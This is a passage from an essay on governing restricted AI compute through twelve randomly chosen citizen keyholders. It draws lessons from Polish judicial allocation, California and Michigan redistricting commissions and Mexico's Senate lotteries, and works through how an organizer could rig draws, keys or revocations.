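The source code stayed secret, and Open Data Kosovo (2023) reported that the Polish Ministry of Justice was still resisting its release. The ministry does keep its description of the system up to date. Its *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025) covers a version that went into use in June 2025.

Data about individual draws are also hard to get. In *II SAB/Lu 183/25* (2026), the administrative court in Lublin (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Lublinie) agreed that such data are public in principle, including the pool and each judge's place in it. But it rejected a man's request for the data on his own criminal appeal because he was pursuing a private interest, and told him he could look in his case file instead. A keyholder lottery should give volunteers an explicit right to the audit data, since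 the people affected by a draw have the best reason to check it.

A court in Warsaw raised the secrecy of the code with the Court of Justice of the European Union. In that case, court officials had removed a judge from her cases, and the program then picked a replacement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* argues that a random draw after an improper removal makes the outcome look like chance, even though the interference happened before the draw. In March 2026, Dean Spielmann, an adviser to the EU court, likewise objected to removals without stated criteria or reasons, but he accepted random allocation by computer if safeguards prevented arbitrary use and interference.

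On October 15, 2026, the EU court ruled that a court still counts as an independent and impartial tribunal when its cases were reassigned this way after the first judge had asked to be released. The EU court added that the system should follow transparent rules that rule out arbitrary use and unauthorized interference, according to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026).

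By then the Polish government had reduced the role of the lottery. Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) reports that the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, let court heads choose two of the three judges in a case, saying this would make the courts more effective.

### Who can follow the mathematics

Few citizens could recalculate a hash tree or rerun MaxEntropy, so most people may still have to take the result of a verifiable draw on trust. In *Large Scale Secure Sortition Part 1*, Gray worries that complicated digital methods don't feel random and won't satisfy people who suspect fraud. He proposes that the public make the random number together. A thousand people each write down a number from 0 to 999 and seal it in an envelope. They all open their envelopes at the same moment, add up the numbers and keep the last three digits. As with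 dice rolled by rival groups, one honest participant is enough to make the result random. Anyone can check it with a video of the event and a calculator.

A ceremony like this could choose the winning panel from a published list of 1,000, and would probably be more convincing than a beacon. But it would make only the seed easier to understand, and the seed is already the easiest part to check. One of Gray's commenters, Keith Sutherland, says that critics of recent citizen lotteries object to how organizers balance the panels, not to the random numbers. The list and the quotas probably deserve more of the public's attention.

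The better reply to the objection is that most people don't need to check the lottery themselves. A few competent checkers may be enough if they come from rival camps, such as an AI company, a group that campaigns against it, and opposing political parties. Each would be glad to catch the organizer helping a rival. If five checkers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a particular fraud, at least one would notice it about 97% of the time. They would lose much of that advantage if they all used the same software or relied on the same expert.

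Rivals also have a motive to allege fraud when they dislike the result. Other checkers could rerun the calculation the same day to refute a false claim about it, but a false claim that the list contains invented people is harder to refute without revealing names. In that case, a checker from the opposing camp should visit the same people, and both checkers should sign a public statement of how many they found.

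## Which body runs the lottery, and what power it keeps

Rival checkers can expose a rigged draw, but some body still has to run the lottery. One authority could do everything, as Poland's justice ministry does with its lottery for judges, or an independent auditor could do so instead. Rival parties could each get a say in who stays on the list. Separate bodies could each handle one step, or the outgoing keyholders could oversee the draw that picks their replacements.

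Giving each step to a separate body, an approach known as separation of duties, can make the lottery more likely to be rigged. Suppose five bodies each run one step, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can rig the result alone, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single authority. If two bodies must approve every step instead, rigging the result requires both bodies at the same step to be corrupt, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Dividing the work therefore helps only if each body has to check what another has done.

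### Two commissions that draw electoral maps

California and Michigan choose the members of their citizen redistricting commissions partly by lot. The commissions draw the boundaries of electoral districts, and politicians care a great deal about who serves because their seats depend on those boundaries. California's rules are in Justia's *Citizens Redistricting Commission Selection Process* (2021) and Public.Law's *Government Code section 8252.5*, and Michigan's are in the Michigan Legislature's *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts*.

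| | California | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the draw | State Auditor | Secretary of State |
| Who screens applicants | Three auditors picked by lot, who judge merit | Secretary of State, from the application forms alone |
| Finalists | 60 | 200 |
| Names that four party leaders may strike | 24 | 20 |
| Seats filled by lot | 8 of 14 | 13 of 13 |
| Who fills a vacancy | The other commissioners | A new draw from the same group of finalists |
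| Who can remove a member | The governor, with two thirds of the state senate | Ten of the commissioners |

California's voters approved their system in 2008 with just 50.7% of the vote, and the California Citizens Redistricting Commission (2022) thinks putting the State Auditor in charge helped build confidence in it. The Auditor first removes applicants with conflicts of interest, such as people who have been lobbyists, party officers or candidates for state or federal office in the past ten years. The Auditor then draws three screeners at random from a pool of independent auditors, one from each of the two largest parties and one from neither. The screeners use their own judgment to choose the 60 applicants they consider most qualified, 20 from each of the same three groups. They may not discuss any applicant with legislators before they present the list.

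The four party leaders in the legislature may then each strike two names from each group. According to the USC Schwarzenegger Institute, the screeners had made the first commission's pool more diverse, but the strikes noticeably reduced the number of Latino applicants before the draw. The leaders can't stop the process by stalling, because under *California Regulations § 60853 Phase V* (California Code of Regulations, 2009), the Auditor draws from all 60 finalists if the legislature's list is late or has fewer than 12 names in any group.

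*Randomly Draw*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires ten days' public notice of the draw, a numbered list of names, and newly bought bingo balls in the manufacturer's packaging. Staff turn the balls in a cage in front of the public, and three come out for each large party and two for everyone else.

Those eight people then choose the last six commissioners. The Auditor's office trains them first, and it may refuse their requests for more information about an applicant if it finds the requests too burdensome or likely to cause delay. Five of the eight, including at least two from each large party and one from neither, must agree on the six.

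Without such a rule, letting the first keyholders choose the rest would be dangerous. Suppose a lottery drew eight of the twelve, and those eight appointed the other four by majority vote. Five supporters of the organizer's plan could then appoint four more and approve any job. If 40% of the pool favored the plan, its supporters would gain that power about 17% of the time, compared with 5.7% if the lottery filled all twelve seats.

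Voters Not Politicians, the campaign behind Michigan's amendment, deliberately avoided a screening panel. It argued that unbiased interviewers would be extremely hard to find and that any element of judgment would invite the parties to interfere. The Secretary of State mails applications to 10,000 random voters, and anyone else who qualifies can apply. Half of the 200 finalists must normally come from people who answered a random mailing, which limits how much of the pool an organized group can fill.

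Michigan's system still leaves some discretion. The constitution requires the finalists to mirror the state's population "as closely as possible". According to the Michigan Independent Citizens Redistricting Commission's *Random Selection*, in 2020 the state allowed deviations of up to 5% for sex, age and region, 3% for race and 2% for Hispanic origin. It did so on the advice of Rehmann, the accounting firm it hired to run the draws. Rehmann wrote an Excel program that drew groups of 200 until one fell within these limits. The firm based its advice partly on preliminary test data. If those data came from real applications, the state set the limits after seeing part of the pool.

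The commission's website calls the Secretary of State's role "purely administrative". That is nearly true of the final draw of 13, which uses no quotas beyond the three party groups, and of the draws that filled vacancies in September and October 2020 and January 2024. The description fits the first draw less well, because the limits determined which groups of finalists were possible.

### What a strike is worth

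Strikes let rival parties remove names from the pool, but their effect depends heavily on the pool's size. The next table applies the two states' numbers to the twelve keys. It assumes that 40% of the finalists favor the organizer's plan, that there are no party groups, and that whoever strikes a name knows that person's opinion.

| Who uses the strikes | Chance of approval with 60 finalists and 24 strikes | Chance of approval with 200 finalists and 20 strikes |
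|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Supporters and opponents, half each | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| Supporters only, using half | 15.9% | 7.0% |
| Supporters only, using all | 65.0% | 9.7% |

Equal strikes favor whichever side is larger. Suppose 24 of 60 finalists support the plan and 36 oppose it. If each camp strikes 12 of the other's people, the supporters lose half their number and the opponents only a third. In a keyholder lottery, giving rivals a few strikes from a large pool would let them remove someone obviously unsuitable without changing the odds much. Michigan's numbers seem about right for that, but California seems to allow too many strikes.

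### The Mexican Senate's two lotteries

Mexico's Senate helped replace the country's judges, and lotteries gave it some influence over who would stand for election. A constitutional reform in September 2024 required that all federal judges be elected by voters. Half of the posts for circuit and district judges would go to a vote in 2025, and the Senate had to decide which half. It would take vacant posts first and draw lots for the rest.

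The Senate's leadership set the method on October 10, two days before the draw. Under its agreement, published by the Senado de la República, officials would number the posts in each circuit and draw either the odd or the even numbers. Two Senate bodies would settle anything the agreement didn't cover.

Each post had about a 50% chance of going to the ballot under this method, but very few combinations were possible. There are 252 ways to choose five posts out of ten, and an odd-or-even draw allows only two of them. Anyone who could put five particular judges on odd numbers would have had a 50% chance of sending all five posts to the ballot, instead of 1 in 252. The agreement limited this risk by listing posts by court and subject, with the judges of multi-member courts in alphabetical order. There is no sign that anyone manipulated the order.

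The second lottery chose candidates, with the president, Congress and the judiciary each having a committee to evaluate applicants and then draw lots among the best. In January 2025 the judiciary's committee stopped work because of court orders against the process. Mexico's federal electoral court (TEPJF) told it to resume, and when it didn't, instructed the Senate's leadership to hold the draw instead. The committee's five members resigned that evening, calling their task "legally impossible" (Ore and Garrison, 2025, *Mexico's Senate to choose judicial candidates by drawing, bypassing evaluation committee*).

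The change of organizer also changed who could be drawn. The committee had planned to test and interview people and draw only from the highest rated. It had only got as far as checking eligibility, so the Senate drew from everyone eligible.

The fullest account of the draw on January 30 is in TEPJF's *Síntesis del juicio SUP-JDC-737/2025 y acumulados* (2025), a draft judgment by Judge Reyes Rodríguez Mondragón that the court's majority rejected. The pool had 1,239 people. The committee had approved 1,046, court rulings had added 183, and the Senate had added 10 without any order. Officials put numbered balls into an urn in front of a notary and a live audience. When a ball came out, a senator or official read the matching name from a list. For at least two of the draws, that list didn't appear on a public screen. Officials repeated one draw after leaving out a man they had mistaken for a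 woman because of his name.

Three unsuccessful applicants complained that the Senate had never published a full list of names and numbers. They couldn't tell whether they had been in the urn, what their numbers were, or whether the winners had the numbers drawn. The official gazette published the winners' names three days later in the Cámara de Senadores' *Lista que contiene la relación de los nombres que resultaron insaculados* (2025).

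On February 12, the court dismissed the complaint without deciding whether the missing list had made the draw unlawful. In TEPJF's *SUP-JDC-737/2025 y acumulados* (2025), the majority reasoned that the draws were over and the committees had dissolved, so it could no longer give the applicants what they wanted. The committees' dissolution was a poor reason to dismiss this complaint, because the Senate's leadership had run the draw and still existed.

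Rodríguez Mondragón and Judge Janine Otálora Malassis dissented from the refusal to review the draw. They pointed out that the campaigns were almost two months away, and that no law made the draw immune from review once the lists had gone out. They would have upheld the draw, because the winning numbers they checked fitted the official list of eligible people, and the notary and the public broadcast provided enough certainty.

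The same court had corrected a mistake in the same draw six days earlier. In TEPJF's *SUP-JDC-783/2025 y SUP-JDC-822/2025 acumulado* (2025), it found that the Senate had drawn a woman for a labor court in one circuit when she had applied for a criminal court in another. Otálora Malassis noted in a separate opinion that the court had dismissed similar complaints on the grounds that it was too late to fix the errors.

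A keyholder lottery should leave every key inactive until a court has ruled on any complaints about the draw. Otherwise the organizer can finish quickly and argue that nobody can undo the result. A short deadline for filing complaints would keep opponents from using this rule to delay the keys indefinitely.

### Bad reasons and permanent staff

The Mexican Senate's draw prevented the committee from showing favoritism, but also from using anything it might have learned from exams and interviews. The political theorist Peter Stone considers this tradeoff basic to all lotteries. As Bagg restates his argument in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, a procedure that allows good reasons to influence a choice also allows bad ones to, and only a random choice excludes both. A lottery is worth using when excluding the bad reasons matters more than losing the good ones.

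The case for random selection is strong for keyholders. A company or government that wanted to run a dangerous computing job would have good reason to choose keyholders who owed it something, and interviews could not reliably detect such debts. A lottery also prevents choosing people for their expertise, but advisers without keys can supply what a random group lacks.

Oliver Dowlen, who studies the history of political lotteries, says they mainly served to keep factions from capturing public office. In Athens, he says, drawing lots made it hard for anyone to keep promoting themselves and their followers. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, conclude that random selection works best for choosing impartial guardians of the political process, rather than lawmakers. They also doubt that anyone can defend a 12-member jury as a fair sample of the population.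 If they are right, the best argument for twelve citizen keyholders is that nobody picked them, and that argument fails if an organizer influences the choice.

Bagg accepts much of this but thinks the task has to be narrow. Lawmaking is so open-ended that citizens chosen by lot would need years of training, and their trainers could steer them. He proposes citizen oversight juries that would sit for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether officials favored a private company at the public's expense. Opposing advocates would present the evidence, so jurors wouldn't depend on a supposedly neutral organizer. Jurors with no political career are also harder to influence with the promise of a good job, and cash bribes and threats are easier to police.

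Critics of sortition reply that a lottery moves power to the people who organize the work. Bagg reports that Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick make a version of this argument, saying that shorter terms would make citizens depend even more on the staff who frame the issues. He also cites Lachlan Umbers's related concern that the staff of a randomly chosen legislature would attract enormous efforts at capture. The objection is powerful for keyholders even if every draw is perfect. The same office recruits and trains each new panel, schedules its meetings and chooses its briefings, so a company can spend years cultivating that office even if it can't predict who will be drawn next.

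Michigan has tried to limit this dependence. Its commissioners elect their chair, make their own rules and hire their own staff. Firing or keeping staff requires votes from all three party groups. Each year the legislature must give the commission at least a quarter as much as the Secretary of State's general budget, and the commission can sue if its funding is inadequate. The Secretary of State serves as the commission's secretary but has no vote. Keyholders with similar rights could choose advisers whom the organizer dislikes.

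The critics are probably right about general-purpose bodies, and Bagg about narrow ones. Keyholders fall in between. They either approve or refuse a job, but whether it is safe enough is an open-ended judgment. That judgment would be narrower if the rules required the developer to prove specific claims, such as that the model cannot leave the data center, and an opposing team argued the other side. Whoever writes the list of claims would then have more influence.

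Bagg also relies on short service, which is harder to arrange when members hold keys. A fresh panel for every job would leave little time for bribery, but someone would have to issue twelve new keys each time. A permanent panel would rarely need new keys, but outsiders would have years to try to corrupt its members. Terms of a year or two, with no reappointment, seem a reasonable compromise.

### Rules and timing

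Even if the draw is perfectly fair, the authority may still write the rules. Lowering the threshold from 8 approvals to 7 would raise the chance of an approving panel from 5.7% to 15.8%. The authority could achieve more by redefining which jobs are restricted, since a job outside the definition needs no keys.

Advance rules help only if someone other than the authority has to approve changes to them. Michigan put its procedure in the state constitution, which leaves the Secretary of State little to decide and bars the legislature from altering the commission. A keyholder scheme could do the same for the threshold, the terms of office and the definition of a restricted job. But AI hardware changes quickly, and a definition based on today's chips could soon be useless. A workable rule might let the authority widen the definition on its own, subject to court review, but require the keyholders'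 consent to narrow it.

The authority running the lottery can also influence the result by choosing when to draw. Suppose support for a type of job is 30% after a serious accident and 50% after a medical breakthrough. The chance of an approving panel is then 0.9% in the first case and 19.4% in the second. An authority that wanted approval could make it about 20 times as likely by drawing after the breakthrough rather than after the accident. It could also keep a friendly panel in office by postponing the next draw, much as Florence's rulers did by delaying new lists of candidates.

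A fixed calendar removes most of this power. Michigan's constitution sets a date for every stage, from applications in January to the final draw by September 1, and the state's supreme court can order the Secretary of State to carry out these duties. Keyholders' keys could expire on a set date, so that an authority couldn't keep a panel it favored in place by delaying the draw. The cluster could not run restricted jobs until a new panel took over, so the developer would also have a reason to demand a timely draw.

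### From a name to a key

A draw produces a name, but a chip checks only whether a signature fits one of its stored public keys. The body that links names to keys could therefore undo the lottery by registering its own key under a winner's name or sending an impostor to collect the winner's device. In Mexico, the equivalent link was the list of names and numbers that officials held during the draw. The case of the woman drawn for the wrong court shows that even an honest organizer can match people to the wrong places.

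Volunteers could prevent most substitutions by creating keys before the draw:

1. Each volunteer creates a private key and a public key when she registers.
2. The organizer includes the public key in her entry and commits to the complete list.
3. She checks the proof that her entry, with her own key, is on the list.
4. If she wins, she uses that key to sign the public key of the more secure device she will use in office.
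5. Observers check the signature, then check that the list of keys in the chips matches the published one.

After the second step, the organizer can no longer swap a real volunteer's key without someone noticing. The organizer could still invent volunteers, so the auditors still have to meet volunteers in person. Some winners will lose their first key, and the rules should require two rival groups to confirm each of these winners' identities in person.

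Copies are harder to detect, because a copied key produces valid signatures. An organizer that supplies the devices could build them to leak every private key. To guard against this, the organizer could supply 24 devices for 12 keyholders, let each keyholder pick one at random, and have rival experts take the other 12 apart. If the organizer had tampered with eight devices, the chance that all eight would escape inspection is about 1 in 1,500.

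The organizer might need fewer copied keys. If five keyholders already agreed with it, three copied keys could be enough, and all three altered devices would escape inspection 11% of the time. If there were 48 devices and the experts opened 36, that chance would fall to 1.3%. These figures assume that the experts recognize any altered device they open, but they might miss a well-hidden flaw in a chip.

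### Cancelling and replacing keys

Someone must be able to cancel a key when its holder dies, loses it or sells their vote. But an authority that can cancel keys alone can block every job by cancelling five, because the seven left are too few to approve one. If the threshold were instead a share of the active keys, such as two thirds, the authority could force approval. With five supporters on the panel, it could cancel the keys of five opponents, and the five supporters would then be more than two thirds of the remaining seven.

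The power to issue replacement keys is greater still. An authority with five supporters on the panel could report that three opponents had lost their keys and give the new ones to its own staff, without changing the draw or the published list of panel members.

One body could suspend a key at once but not replace it, while another could issue a replacement only after the holder had had time to object. A suspension could lapse after two weeks unless a court or the other keyholders confirmed it, and the rules could limit how often anyone could suspend a key. An abusive authority could then delay compute jobs but not approve them.

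Who makes removals permanent matters more. California leaves that decision to elected politicians, which would be a poor model for keyholders whose decisions might anger a government. In Michigan, ten of the 13 commissioners must agree to remove a colleague, who first gets a chance to respond, and outsiders have no direct part in the decision. A similar rule could work for the twelve keys if the chips accepted a new list of public keys only when eight current keyholders had signed it.

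Under that rule, five corrupt keyholders could protect each other from removal by refusing to sign, and if five people lost their keys in the same disaster, nobody could ever update the list. The internet's root key has separate recovery holders for emergencies, but a recovery group that can replace compute keys is a second set of keyholders, and somebody has to choose it too. The safest compromise is probably to give the recovery keys to several rival institutions, require most of them to act together, and program the chips to accept the new list only after, say, 60 days' public notice.

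Court review has a similar problem. A judge can order an official to restore a cancelled key, but the chips respond only to signatures, so a court without a key depends on the people with keys to obey. Giving a court a key that can change the list would make it a keyholder. Michigan's supreme court is a useful model for the rest of the process because it can send a faulty electoral map back to the commission but cannot write a replacement. A court could likewise suspend a key or order the organizer to repeat a step, while the keyholders kept the power to add new keys.

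### Who chooses the organizer

The body that runs the lottery must itself be selected. If politicians appoint it, they may choose someone who will help them. If a lottery selects it, someone must be chosen to run that lottery too, and so on.

California used an extra lottery to choose its screeners, and ancient Athens used one to choose the man who loaded the jurors' tickets. Someone still has to run the extra lottery, but that is a smaller problem. A draw of three auditors from a public list of professionals needs no mass mailing and few quotas, and rivals can check every name in an afternoon. An official could influence the draw only through the definition of a qualified auditor, which is easy to read and dispute.

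Letting the outgoing keyholders run the next draw could make one bad result permanent, although it seems to avoid the regress by making each panel responsible for its successor. Suppose every honest draw has a 5.7% chance of seating eight supporters of the organizer, and a panel with eight supporters always arranges a similar successor. After ten draws, the chance that the organizer has captured the panel is 1 − 0.943^10, or about 44%. If the draws were independent, the chance for each panel would stay at 5.7%.

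Outgoing keyholders would be more useful as witnesses. If each could inspect the records and publish an objection without the others' permission, one honest member would be enough to raise the alarm. They should have no power to choose successors, change the list or cancel the result, because a captured panel could use any of these powers to protect itself or demand a redraw.

In both American states, the chain of appointments ended with the voters, who approved California's commission in 2008 and added Michigan's to the state constitution in 2018. The campaigners who drafted those measures had a lot of power, but they used it once, in public, before anyone knew who would apply. An organizer that follows such rules has few choices left to make, so it matters less who appoints it.

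A vote works less well for a cluster whose effects cross borders. If several countries or companies shared such a cluster, each could appoint a co-organizer with the right to inspect everything and to object before the random number was drawn. No single country or company should be able to block the lottery permanently, so a court or arbitrator would need to settle objections by a fixed date.

The first panel needs the most protection, because no earlier keyholders exist to approve its keys. Until those keys are in place, the chip manufacturer or the cluster's operator controls what the hardware will accept. The first draw and the key ceremony should happen before the cluster runs any restricted job. Rival experts should be present when technicians load the list of accepted keys and disable the old way of changing it. If the experts can't confirm that the old way is disabled, the cluster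 shouldn't start.
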